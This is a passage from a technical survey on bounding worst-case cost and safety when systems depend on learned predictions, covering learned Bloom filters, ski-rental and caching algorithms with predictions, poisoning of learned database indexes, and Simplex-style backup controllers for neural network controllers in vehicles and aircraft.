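| Repeat a known false positive | works every time | works every time | fails after the correction |

An operator of a secured learned filter could keep a separate list of discovered false positives and check it before answering yes, but an attacker can make that list large. If backup A has a 5% false positive rate, a million different high-scoring queries produce about 50,000 entries. At 16 bytes each, they take 0.8 megabytes, more than the model could have saved in the email example. An adaptive filter needs less space because it corrects a false positive by lengthening a fingerprint. With the six-bit steps that Sabale and colleagues used in their hostile test, 50,000 corrections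 would take about 0.04 megabytes plus some bookkeeping.

A routed filter with adaptive filters as its two backups might combine both kinds of protection, since the model would still only determine which backup to use for each query. Sabale and colleagues leave combinations of learned and adaptive filters to future work, and the proofs for PRP-LBF and Cuckoo-LBF do not cover backups that change after a query.

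## How are running costs bounded when a prediction is wrong?

When a Bloom filter in front of a database gives a false positive, users still get the right answer, and the database only wastes a disk read. Many systems use learned components in a similar way, so a bad prediction can waste time, memory or money but can't make the output wrong. A worst-case bound for such a system limits this waste.

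### Consistency and robustness

The theory of these limits concerns online algorithms, which make decisions one at a time without knowing what comes next. Computer scientists compare an online algorithm's cost with the optimum, the lowest cost achievable with the whole input known in advance. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys online algorithms that also receive a prediction. Two numbers describe such an algorithm, both defined using ALG(I, p), its cost on input I with prediction p, and OPT(I), the optimum for that input.

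- The algorithm has consistency c if ALG(I, p) ≤ c · OPT(I) for every input I whenever p is correct.
- It has robustness r if ALG(I, p) ≤ r · OPT(I) for every input I and every prediction p.

If the algorithm makes random choices, ALG is its expected cost. Some problems also allow a fixed extra cost that does not grow with the input.

Lower numbers are better for both consistency and robustness, so a robustness of 3 is a stronger guarantee than a robustness of 10. Robustness is a worst-case bound in the sense used for filters, because it holds even if an attacker replaces the predictor. Consistency measures how much a good predictor can help.

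### Renting or buying skis

The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, and does not know how many days the season will last. For a season of T days, the lowest possible cost is the smaller of T and 100. Without a forecast, the skier can rent for 99 days and buy at the start of day 100. At worst the season ends that day, and the skier has paid 199 instead of 100. No rule that uses neither a forecast nor random choices can guarantee a cost much below twice the lowest possible.

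Zhao and colleagues work through a forecast-based rule by Purohit and colleagues. The rule has a trust setting λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. The skier buys at the start of day 100λ if the forecast is for 100 days or more, and at the start of day 100/λ otherwise. With λ = 1/2, these are days 50 and 200. The table gives the worst season for each wrong forecast.

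| Forecast | Actual season | Skier pays | Optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 100 days or more (forecast right) | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | 50 days (forecast wrong) | 49 + 100 = 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| under 100 days | under 100 days (forecast right) | rent only | the same | 1 |
| under 100 days | 200 days or more (forecast wrong) | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

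The skier therefore pays at most about 1.5 times the optimum when the forecast is right and about 3 times when it is wrong. In general, the rule has consistency 1 + λ and robustness 1 + 1/λ. Trusting the forecast more lowers the first number and raises the second, so λ = 1/10 gives 1.1 and 11. When the purchase price is large, no deterministic rule can improve either number without worsening the other.

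The limit holds because the forecast only determines which of two purchase dates the skier uses, and each date has its own worst case. A hostile forecaster cannot make the skier buy on the first day or rent forever. Similarly, the model's score in a routed filter only determines which of two secured filters is used. Trusting the prediction also has a similar drawback in both designs, since a skier who ignored the forecast could have kept the limit at 2.

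A forecast that is only slightly wrong need not cost three times the optimum. If it misses the true length by η days, the ratio is also at most:

1 + λ + η / ((1 − λ) · OPT)

Suppose the forecast is 110 days and the season lasts 90. The formula limits the skier's cost to 1.94 times the optimum of 90, and the skier actually pays 149, or 1.66 times the optimum. The guarantee weakens gradually as the error grows, a property researchers call smoothness. The formula does not help the skier choose λ, because nobody knows η until the season is over.

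### Why one coin toss does not cap the loss

A simpler way to combine the forecast with a safe rule is to toss a coin at the start. On heads, the skier follows the forecast, buying on the first day if it predicts a long season and never buying otherwise. On tails, the skier ignores the forecast and buys on day 100. If the forecast is right, the expected cost is at most (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 times the optimum, the same bound as the rule with λ = 1/2.

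But if the forecast is wrong, the loss has no limit. The same choice arises for a company that can rent or buy a machine, and a machine may run for years. If the forecast is for under 100 days and the company needs the machine for 1,000, the expected cost is half of 1,000 plus half of 199, or about 600. This is six times the optimum. If the company needs it for 10,000 days, the ratio is 51. Zhao and colleagues give the general formula for a mixture that trusts the prediction with probability 1 − λ:

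expected cost = (1 − λ) · cost of trusting + λ · cost of the safe rule

If the first cost can grow without limit, so can the sum, unless λ is 1, which means the algorithm never trusts the prediction. The false positive rate of a routed filter is also a weighted average, but both rates in it are bounded.

### Caching with predictions

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of k pages from a larger, slower one. A request for a page in the cache is a hit. Any other request is a miss, and the system has to load the page and evict another one if the cache is full. Users get the right page in either case, so the choice of which page to evict affects only speed. The running cost is the number of misses.

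With the whole future known, the best rule is to evict the page whose next request is furthest away, as László Belady showed in 1966. Real systems cannot see the future. Many evict the least recently used page instead, a rule known as LRU, which can cause up to k times as many misses as the optimum. No rule without random choices can guarantee less. With random choices, the best possible guarantee is the harmonic sum:

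H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

For a cache of 100 pages, LRU's limit is 100 and H(100) is about 5.19. A simple randomised algorithm called Marker has a limit of 2H(k) − 1, or about 9.4. It works in phases and never evicts a page already requested in the current phase.

A model can predict when each page will next be needed, and the system can then apply Belady's rule, which evicts the page needed furthest in the future. With perfect predictions this gives the optimum, so its consistency is 1. With bad predictions, the ratio of its misses to the optimum can grow without limit. *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a cache that holds two pages, a and b, and requests that alternate between c and b forever, starting with c. Evicting a to load c gives the optimum of one miss. But if the predictor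 always predicts that a will be requested soonest, the system evicts b to load c, then c to load b, and misses on every request.

### How Guard limits the damage

Chen and colleagues propose a method called Guard, which follows the predictor until it detects a mistake. Guard divides time into phases and keeps a list of old pages, which were in the cache when the current phase began and have not been requested since.

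1. If the page is in the cache, serve it and remove it from the list of old pages if it is there.
2. If the page is missing and the cache is full, check the list. If the list is empty, start a new phase by removing all guards and listing every page in the cache as old.
3. If Guard evicted the requested page earlier in this phase, evict a random page from the list. Then load the requested page and guard it, so that nothing can evict it until the phase ends.
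4. Otherwise, let the predictor choose which unguarded page to evict, and load the requested page.
5. Remove the evicted page from the list if it is there.

In the two-page example, the first request for c starts a phase with a and b on the list. The bad predictor evicts b. The next request is for b, which Guard evicted in this phase, so Guard evicts a page from the list, which now contains only a. The cache then holds b and c, and there are no more misses after these two, instead of a million.

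The test in step 3 detects evictions that were not optimal. Suppose Guard evicted page b, and a new request for b arrives while another page, a, has stayed in the cache without being requested. Evicting a instead would have saved a miss, so evicting b was a mistake. Chen and colleagues prove that the test never detects a mistake when predictions are perfect. In that case, Guard always follows the predictor and keeps its consistency of 1.

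With arbitrary predictions, Guard's expected number of misses is at most 2H(k − 1) + 2 times the optimum. For a cache of 100 pages this is about 12.4, and for 10,000 pages it is still only 21.6. The limit grows slowly because of the random choice in step 3. Call a page new if it was not in the cache when the phase began. A request for a new page may lead the predictor to evict the old page that users will need soonest. When a request for that page arrives, Guard evicts a random old page, and there may soon be a request for that one too. But old pages leave the list as users request them, and on average about half of the remaining ones have gone by the time the randomly chosen page is needed. If x old pages remain, the expected number of further random evictions L(x) satisfies:

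L(x) ≤ 1 + (L(1) + L(2) + … + L(x − 1)) / x

The solution is L(x) ≤ H(x). Each new page therefore causes at most 1 + H(k − 1) misses on average, one from the predictor's choice and the rest from random evictions. The optimal algorithm misses at least once for every two new pages, so Guard has at most 2 + 2H(k − 1) times as many misses on average. Chen and colleagues also construct a sequence of requests that reaches this bound, so a better analysis of Guard could not lower it.

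The bound assumes that requests do not depend on Guard's random choices. If all requests are for the same 101 pages and the cache holds 100, an attacker who can tell which page is missing can make every request a miss by always asking for that page. The optimum is at most about one miss in 100 requests, so Guard has about 100 times as many misses as the optimum, which matches LRU's worst-case limit. Random choices stop helping here for the same reason they do in an ordinary Bloom filter facing an adaptive attacker. The bound also counts only misses. Guard adds a small, constant amount of work per request, not including the time the predictor takes.

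### Why switching between caches costs misses

Another approach is to simulate both the algorithm that follows the predictions and a safe one, and imitate whichever has had fewer misses so far. This works well when switching between them takes no extra work, but two caching algorithms usually hold different pages. If they have no pages in common when the system switches, it has to load up to k pages, and each load is a miss. An analysis that just takes the lower of the two algorithms' miss counts leaves out these extra misses.

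The comparison is also slow to detect bad predictions. LRU may be doing far worse than the optimum, so the predictor can make many mistakes before it falls behind LRU. A method by Wei that switches between blind prediction and LRU has a limit of 2k, or 200 for a cache of 100 pages. It also has a consistency of 2, so even with perfect predictions it guarantees no better than twice the optimum. The F&R method finds mistakes sooner by recomputing the optimum for all past requests at each miss. It has a consistency of 1, but its total computing time grows with the square of the number of requests.

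Randomly choosing between trusting the predictor and playing safe can work in caching if the algorithm chooses again for each eviction. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) adds predictions to Marker in this way. With probability τ, the algorithm evicts the page that the predictor recommends, but only if Marker could also have evicted it. Otherwise it makes Marker's random choice. With τ = 1/2, the limit is 4H(k), or about 21 for 100 pages. Marker's protection of recently requested pages limits the harm from each bad recommendation, and half of the evictions are made without the predictor. The drawback is a consistency of 4, partly because the protection also prevents some evictions that a perfect predictor would recommend.

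| Method, with a cache of 100 pages | Limit with perfect predictions | Limit with any predictions |
|---|---|---|
| LRU (no predictor) | 100 | 100 |
| Marker (no predictor) | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Blind prediction | 1 | none |
| Switching between blind prediction and LRU | 2 | 200 |
| Switching between blind prediction and Marker | 2 | 18.7 |
| New coin toss for each eviction, τ = 1/2 | 4 | 20.7 |
| Guard | 1 | 12.4 |

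### Approaching the best possible limit

Guard's limit of 12.4 is more than twice 5.19, the best that any online algorithm can achieve. The same group closed most of this gap a year later. *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm with a consistency of 1 and a limit of H(k) plus a constant. At the smallest budget they tested, the steps of the proof add up to H(k) + 2, or about 7.2 for 100 pages. That is lower than Marker's limit, even though Marker does not use predictions.

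The algorithm gives the predictor a budget. It keeps track of every set of pages that an optimal plan could currently have in its cache. If a requested page is in none of these sets, even the optimal plan has a miss, so the algorithm follows the predictor and resets the budget to a small number, such as 1. On any other miss, it follows the predictor only if there is budget left, and each such eviction uses one unit. When the budget is empty, it uses the eviction rule of a randomised algorithm that achieves a competitive ratio of H(k) without predictions. It can increase the budget if the predictor's recent choices have led to long runs of hits. The predictor's mistakes therefore add only a constant number of misses for each miss in the optimal plan.

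A tighter limit did not mean fewer misses in practice. The tests in both papers used memory traces from SPEC CPU2006, a set of standard programs, and a processor cache that works in groups of 16 lines (k = 16). Two simple predictors relied on how often a program had requested each page. The newer paper's table omits Guard, but its figures for the older methods almost exactly match those in the earlier paper, so the results are comparable.

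| Method | Misses above the optimum, first predictor | Misses above the optimum, second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| LRU (no predictor) | 48% | 48% |
| Blind prediction | 40% | 26% |
| Guard | 23% | 20% |
| Budget method (smallest budget) | 25% | 22% |

Guard was slightly ahead with both predictors, even though its limit is higher. All of these results are far below the limits, and Guard's limit is 8.6 times the optimum at k = 16. Guard also did better than blind prediction, so in these tests the protection did not worsen results on ordinary data. Protecting the learned filters, by contrast, always took memory.

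### Predicting where a key is stored

The database described in the first section uses a learned index, in which a model guesses where a key sits in a sorted list. A bad guess can make the search longer but cannot make the answer wrong, because the program still compares the query with the stored keys. An ordinary binary search compares the query with the middle key, discards half of the list and repeats, which takes about 28 comparisons for 200 million keys. If the true position is never more than 128 places from the model's guess, the program has to search only 257 positions, and nine comparisons are enough.

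Exponential search, a common method, checks the keys 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places away from the predicted position until it passes the query, then does a binary search within the last gap. Even if a model built by an attacker always predicts the wrong end of the list, the search takes about twice as many comparisons as a binary search of the whole list, or about 55 for 200 million keys.

A program that searches only a fixed window relies more on its model. Zhao and colleagues point out that a maximum error holds only for the model the builder checked, not for arbitrary predictions. If someone later changed the model, the window might not contain a stored key, and the index would report it as absent. To prevent this, the program can check that the query lies between the keys at the two ends of the window, and search the whole list if it does not.

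Poisoning does not cause this problem, because the builder computes the model from the poisoned list and checks the error for every key in it. An attacker who inserts keys can therefore only make the index larger or slower. (They may also learn about other people's keys by timing lookups, which a limit on cost does not prevent.)

### The PGM-index has a proved size limit

The designer of a PGM-index, a learned index made of straight-line segments, chooses a maximum error ε. The program that builds the index then finds the fewest segments that keep every stored key within ε places of its predicted position. For n keys, it needs at most n/(2ε) segments, because a flat line through the middle of any 2ε neighbouring positions is within ε of all of them, so a segment can always cover at least 2ε keys. With 200 million keys and ε = 128, the maximum is about 780,000 segments.

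The poisoning study by Sato and colleagues measures how close an attacker can get to this limit. Inserting a key moves every later key up by one position, so where the real keys are far apart, a run of consecutive poison keys creates a steep jump in position that a straight line cannot follow. If the real keys are sparse enough, 2ε + 1 poison keys beside the first key of a segment end that segment almost at once. The attack program goes through the list from left to right, tries ten different numbers of poison keys for each segment, and chooses the one that seems to use the budget best. It took between 1 and 15 hours per data set.

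Sato and colleagues tested the attack on six real and three synthetic data sets with 200 million or 800 million keys each. Here are four of the real data sets, with ε = 128 and poison keys equal to 10% of the legitimate keys.

| Data set | Segments before | Segments after | Proved limit after | PGM-index after | B+-tree after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YCSB | 663 | 79,800 | 859,000 | 1.2 MB | 15.6 MB |
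| Longitudes | 13,700 | 92,400 | 859,000 | 1.4 MB | 15.6 MB |
| Face | 256,000 | 374,000 | 859,000 | 5.9 MB | 15.6 MB |
| Amzn | 268,000 | 670,000 | 3.4 million | 10.5 MB | 62.3 MB |

The 120-fold growth mentioned in the first section occurred on YCSB. It is by far the largest, mainly because that index started with only 663 segments. On six of the seven data sets with 200 million keys, the attack added about 80,000 segments, which is close to the number expected, since 20 million poison keys make about 78,000 groups of 257. An index that starts with 256,000 segments therefore grows by less than half.

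The poisoned index always stayed well below the size limit, and it was still smaller than the B+-tree on all six real data sets. On YCSB, its size advantage shrank from more than a thousandfold to thirteenfold. The attack had less effect on speed, because the maximum error of 128 still applied. Lookups took at most 1.22 times as long, probably because a larger index fits less well in the processor's cache. On YCSB, the slowdown removed almost all of the speed advantage, with the poisoned PGM-index taking 0.79 microseconds per lookup and the B+-tree 0.80.

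Sato and colleagues also prove limits on how many segments an attacker can add. Each inserted key adds at most one segment, because the old line still fits the keys before it and the same line raised by one position fits the keys after it. For 20 million poison keys, this limit is much weaker than the n/(2ε) limit, but they give a program that computes a tighter one for a particular data set. For YCSB, the computed limit is 130,000 segments for any choice of 20 million keys. An operator who allocated enough memory for that many segments, only about 2 megabytes, would be safe from any attack of that size.

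A designer can also fix the size of the model and let the error vary. RMI, an earlier learned index, does this. In the same tests, it stayed at 0.19 megabytes, but its lookups became up to 1.33 times slower. The choice between fixing the size and fixing the error determines whether an attack increases memory use or lookup time.

### ALEX has no such limit

ALEX is a learned index for data that changes often. It divides the keys among many small arrays, each with its own linear model, and leaves gaps so that new keys fit without moving many old ones. When an array fills up, ALEX expands or splits it based on an estimate of future work. Zhao and colleagues find no theorem that limits the work ALEX does when its predictions are bad, and they classify its performance as an experimental result. The PGM-index, in contrast, has a version for changing data with proved limits on the work needed for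 insertions and deletions.

*Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (Jue, 2026) tests two attacks on ALEX, using four data sets. In the first, the attacker adds poison keys before the operator builds the index, choosing those that most increase the error of a straight line fitted to the positions. The indexes had up to 100,000 real keys, and the attacker added 5% to 20% as many poison keys. Lookups took at most 3% longer than on clean data and were sometimes faster, so the attack had no clear effect.

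In the second, the attacker inserts keys while the index is running. Jue started with indexes of up to about a million keys and inserted up to 200,000 more in batches, timing lookups of the original keys after each batch. In one version of the attack, the attacker can see inside the index, finds the largest array, and inserts keys next to its longest run without gaps, which forces ALEX to expand or split the array. In the other, the attacker cannot see inside and inserts keys at random from the whole range. Both versions slowed lookups by up to 2.7 or 2.8 times, and by the end the random version often slowed them as much as the other. The slowdown was smallest on the Facebook data, where the inserted keys fell among only a small share of the original ones.

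The result is harder to interpret because random keys succeeded. An attacker who uses no information about the index is hard to distinguish from a customer whose data has changed, and Jue notes that some of the damage other studies attribute to attacks may be ordinary sensitivity to the data. Jue compared ALEX with a conventional B-tree only in the first experiment, so it is unclear how much the same insertions would have slowed a B-tree.

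The slowdown of 2.8 times for ALEX is only the largest that Jue measured, and a different attack could do worse. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* mentions earlier attacks that force ALEX into exponential-time behaviour. The PGM-index has a larger proportional increase, 120 times, but its growth cannot exceed a number that the operator can calculate in advance. To get a similar guarantee for ALEX, an operator could keep a B-tree of the same keys and use it whenever a lookup in ALEX takes too many steps. That would limit lookup time, but the B-tree would take up the memory that a learned index is supposed to save, and every insertion would have to update both structures.

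## How does a backup controller keep a neural network controller safe?

When a learned index makes a bad prediction, the database can search the whole list, and users lose only time. A bad command from a controller, the program that steers a vehicle or runs a machine, can't be undone, because the vehicle has already moved by the time anyone notices. Giving control to a neural network is therefore risky, even if it usually performs better than any controller engineers could write by hand.

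Testing cannot remove the risk that a neural network controller will fail. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" only if it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 114 years to log that many hours, and retraining the network would restart the count.

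In the Simplex architecture, a switch monitors the vehicle and gives control to either an unverified main controller or a simple backup controller with a proved safety guarantee. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) developed it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* so that engineers could safely upgrade a running system even if the new modules contained errors. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) demonstrated it in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* on a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. The main controller can be a neural network because the safety argument does not depend on how that controller works.

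### Checking the state instead of the answer

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces the idea with a sorting problem. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. The system runs the fast program first, allowing it to rearrange the items but not to change, add or delete any. The system then checks that the output is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the output is out of order, or the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list, so the final answer is right whatever the fast program does.

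A command to a vehicle is harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether it is the best one, or even a good one. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would lead to. If the backup could still keep the vehicle safe from that state, the system carries out the command. Otherwise, the backup takes over. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller of its own and a secondary one based on the older 747's. When the newer controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions the older one can handle.

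### States from which the backup can recover

A vehicle's state must be recoverable as well as allowed, meaning that if the backup took over there, it would keep the vehicle in allowed states forever. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is allowed because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because no controller can prevent the crash.

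Let R be the set of recoverable states, x the current state and u the command from the network. Let f(x, u) be the state one time step later. The switching rule is:

carry out u if f(x, u) is in R; otherwise carry out the backup's command

If the vehicle starts in R, it never leaves. When the switch accepts u, it has already checked that the next state is in R. When the switch rejects u, the vehicle is still in R, and the backup keeps it there by the definition of R. This holds for every output the network could give, so an attacker who replaced the network could not cause a violation.

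Retraining the network does not require a new proof, because R depends only on the vehicle, the backup and the definition of an allowed state. A learned Bloom filter, by contrast, needs new backup filters whenever its model changes.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at speed v, and the backup simply brakes as hard as it can. The brakes take r seconds to engage, during which the car covers a distance of rv. They then slow the car at a rate b, so it stops after another v/b seconds. Its average speed during that time is v/2, which gives:

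stopping distance = rv + v²/(2b)

The state is recoverable if the wall is at least the stopping distance away. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with r = 0.5 seconds and b = 8 m/s², that distance is 10 + 25 = 35 metres.

Suppose the network outputs a new command every 0.1 seconds and the wall is 37.5 metres away. The switch calculates the state after each possible command.

| Network's command | Speed after 0.1 s | Distance left | Stopping distance | Decision |
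|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 20.3 m/s | 35.5 m | 35.9 m | reject |
| Hold speed | 20.0 m/s | 35.5 m | 35.0 m | accept |
| Slow down at 1 m/s² | 19.9 m/s | 35.5 m | 34.7 m | accept |

If the network holds the car's speed, the car will be 35.5 metres from the wall at the next decision. Holding speed again would leave 33.5 metres, which is too short to stop in, so the backup takes over and the car stops half a metre from the wall. A switch that waited until the car could no longer stop in time would act 0.1 seconds later, and the car would hit the wall at about 18 km/h.

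The guarantee restricts when the network can control the car. If the backup braked at only 4 m/s², the stopping distance would be 60 metres, and the backup would have to take over 25 metres earlier. If a hostile network drove straight at the wall every time, the car would always stop safely but might never reach its destination.

Hobbs and colleagues also describe a gentler method, active set invariance filtering, which replaces an unacceptable command with the closest acceptable one. In the first row of the table, the car would accelerate at about 1.6 m/s² instead of braking hard. This avoids abrupt interventions, which can wear out equipment and alarm passengers, but it takes more computation. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that the calculation may also fail to find an acceptable command in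 time.

### Storing an escape plan

R has a simple formula for a braking car. For a group of aircraft, whose motion follows complicated nonlinear equations, it may be impractical to find R and prove that a backup keeps them inside it. Mehmood and colleagues propose a version called Black-Box Simplex, which doesn't require the backup controller to be verified in advance. A checking program examines each escape plan while the system runs and always keeps one that has passed. Each time step has four stages.

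1. The main controller outputs a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan that starts with this command and continues with an escape, such as "hold speed for one step, then brake and stay still".
3. The checking program simulates the plan. If the plan would keep the vehicle in allowed states forever, it replaces the stored plan. Otherwise, or if the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
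4. The vehicle carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the program deletes that command. If only one command is left, the vehicle repeats it indefinitely.

The proof is by induction on the time steps. At the start, the system needs one safe plan, which for a parked car can be to stay parked. Suppose that the stored plan is safe at some step. The program replaces it only with a plan that passes the check, so the plan it follows is also safe. After the system carries out the first command, the rest of that plan is safe from the next state, because the check covered the whole future. The system therefore has a safe plan at every step.

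The proof assumes nothing about either controller. The backup controller can itself be a neural network, because it only proposes plans. The stored plan and the checking program together form the backup structure, in the sense used for filters.

A checking program that rejected every plan would also satisfy the theorem, but the car would never move. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the main controller stays in control at every step if its commands always leave an escape, the backup controller finds an escape whenever one exists, and the checking program accepts every safe plan. They call this result transparency.

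### Robots and aircraft

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulations. In the first set, robots started evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each had to reach the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of another. Both controllers chose their commands by numerical optimisation, and the experimenters made them unreliable by stopping the optimisation early.

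With seven robots, the backup controller proposed paths that crossed at step 11. The checking program rejected the plan, and all the robots followed the stored plan safely out of the circle. With 12 robots, the program rejected ten plans and returned control to the main controller whenever a new plan passed. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. The experimenters also made the program check every path that small errors in position, speed or motion could cause. For seven robots, this took about two milliseconds of the 300 between commands.

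The published check for the robots has a gap, however. It requires that the robots stay 1.7 units apart during the plan and that their straight paths afterwards do not cross. Two robots moving towards each other on parallel lines one unit apart can meet both conditions and still pass too close later. This probably didn't affect the experiments, because the backup controller steered the robots outwards. But the safety theorem assumes a correct checking program, and this one could accept an unsafe plan. A better test is whether every pair of robots is moving apart when the plan ends, since two objects moving apart at constant velocity keep moving apart.

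The aircraft simulations used a test of that kind. The main controller flew a group of F-16s straight across a circle, on paths that would have made them collide in the middle. The backup controller used neural networks trained to compress a collision avoidance table of hundreds of gigabytes. The table covered only two aircraft, so each F-16 ran the networks against every other aircraft and followed the advice about the closest one. The first stored plan was for all the F-16s to fly in clockwise circles forever. The required separation was 1,500 feet, three times the distance that defines a near mid-air collision.

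| Number of aircraft | Closest distance using the networks directly | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The networks failed with three aircraft and with 15. With four, they were safe but turned the aircraft much further than necessary, while Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to their intended routes.

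Computing speed could be a problem outside a simulation. The program simulates one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time on a laptop, so it would simulate 15 aircraft, one after another, at less than four times real time. The aircraft receive new commands every two seconds, so the program could look only about seven seconds ahead between commands. At the networks' strongest turn rate of 3 degrees per second, a quarter turn takes 30 seconds. A real system would therefore need faster code or several processors. Otherwise most checks would not finish in time, and the aircraft would stay safe but spend most of the flight following old escape plans.

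### Returning control and retraining the network

In the original Simplex design, the backup stayed in control until someone re-enabled the main controller. This is safe, but a single bad command from the main controller can end the mission. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a rule for returning control to the neural network and a way to retrain it while the backup is in control.

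Their first example is a simulated rover that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, it needs 0.2 metres to stop. It also has to stay 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and the designers add a centimetre to allow for gaps between its distance sensors. At top speed, the backup therefore takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The network gets control back when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres, the distance the rover can cover in five time steps, keeps control from switching back and forth too often. The return distance does not affect safety, as long as it is large enough that the backup would not have to take over again immediately.

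While the backup drives, the network keeps computing commands, which the rover does not carry out. A program simulates each command for one step and gives the network a large penalty if the resulting state would be unrecoverable. The backup had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 updates of the network. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points, stopping a run when the backup would have had to act.

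| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Backup would have taken over | 100 | 8 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

These updates, which focused on situations the rover encountered, helped more than another three million steps of ordinary training. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller in unfamiliar places.

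The penalty is important to the method. In a separate experiment, Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum. When the training program replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup's and trained the network on that instead, the finished networks gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. Networks penalized for their own bad commands gave none. A backup can therefore prevent accidents during training and still leave the network unable to work without it, presumably because the network never learns that its own commands were bad.

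The second example is an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose dangerously, and the controller cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. The backup therefore turns off the pump, and it has to take over while the amount of insulin in the body is still safe. Phan and colleagues deliberately used a poorly trained network. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

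This guarantee covers only low blood glucose. High blood glucose is also harmful, but turning off the pump does not lower it. A hostile network that never delivered insulin would give the same command as the backup, so the switch would never override it.

### What the proof assumes about the vehicle

The proofs apply to a real vehicle only if their mathematical model of it is accurate. If the road in the braking example is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop. A switch set for 8 m/s² acts at 35.5 metres, and the car hits the wall at about 43 km/h. Designers can calculate R for the worst braking they expect, but then the switch takes control from the network earlier on dry roads too. Damage can also make the model wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note that a physical failure changes how a vehicle responds, so the original Simplex design may no longer work.

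The switch also needs accurate sensors. If the distance sensor reads one metre too high, the car in the example hits the wall at about 10 km/h. Hobbs and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a faulty navigation system causes an aircraft's automatic recovery to roll it upside down and pull towards the ground. Engineers guard against sensor errors by checking that readings arrive on time and lie within a reasonable range. If a neural network estimates the distance from camera images, the guarantee depends on a learned component again, even if a different network drives the car.

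The calculation also has to finish in time. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, calculate how far ahead a monitor must check. Suppose it observes the vehicle every ε seconds, each check takes less than ε seconds, and the backup needs h seconds of warning. Each check then has to cover the next 2ε + h seconds, because one interval passes during the calculation and another before the next result is ready. The braking car needs three seconds to stop, so a monitor that observes it every 0.1 seconds has to check 3.2 seconds ahead. If a check takes longer than ε seconds, the proof no longer applies.

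Finally, Sha requires that faults in the main controller cannot corrupt the backup or the switch. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware, so that a crash does not stop the checking program, and setting a time limit in case a controller gives no command.

### How far practice follows the theory

The best-documented system of this kind in service protects aircraft from human errors. Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began installing on F-16 fighters in 2014, predicts the path of an automatic recovery and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the recovery would soon be too late, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet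 above the ground.

The requirements for Auto GCAS were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. The system does not act during landing or refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a part it depends on has failed, and the pilot can turn it off. Tests showed that pilots would accept an intervention in the last 1.5 seconds before it was too late to avoid a collision. One pilot said that a single false alarm would probably lead others to turn the system off. These exceptions made the system acceptable, but they leave gaps in its protection that the ideal switch assumed in the proof would not have.

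Aviation also has a standard for such designs, although it does not replace approval by a regulator. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which is still active, covers drones of all sizes and may apply to parts of crewed aircraft. It describes four parts built around the unverified function: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. Developers have to make these parts as reliable as a safety assessment requires, but the function itself can lack the usual evidence, and they can upgrade it later with few changes to the approval. One of the standard's worked examples is an autopilot based on machine learning. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) had already proposed using an earlier version of the standard for learned components.

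The standard leaves the integration of hardware and software to other procedures, and its publisher only expects it to help developers get approval for functions that have been hard to certify. The neural network results from Phan and colleagues and from Mehmood and colleagues all come from simulations. Hobbs and colleagues list run-time protection for walking robots, small drones and road vehicles, so the method has spread beyond fighter aircraft. This list does not show that regulators have certified a neural network controller.

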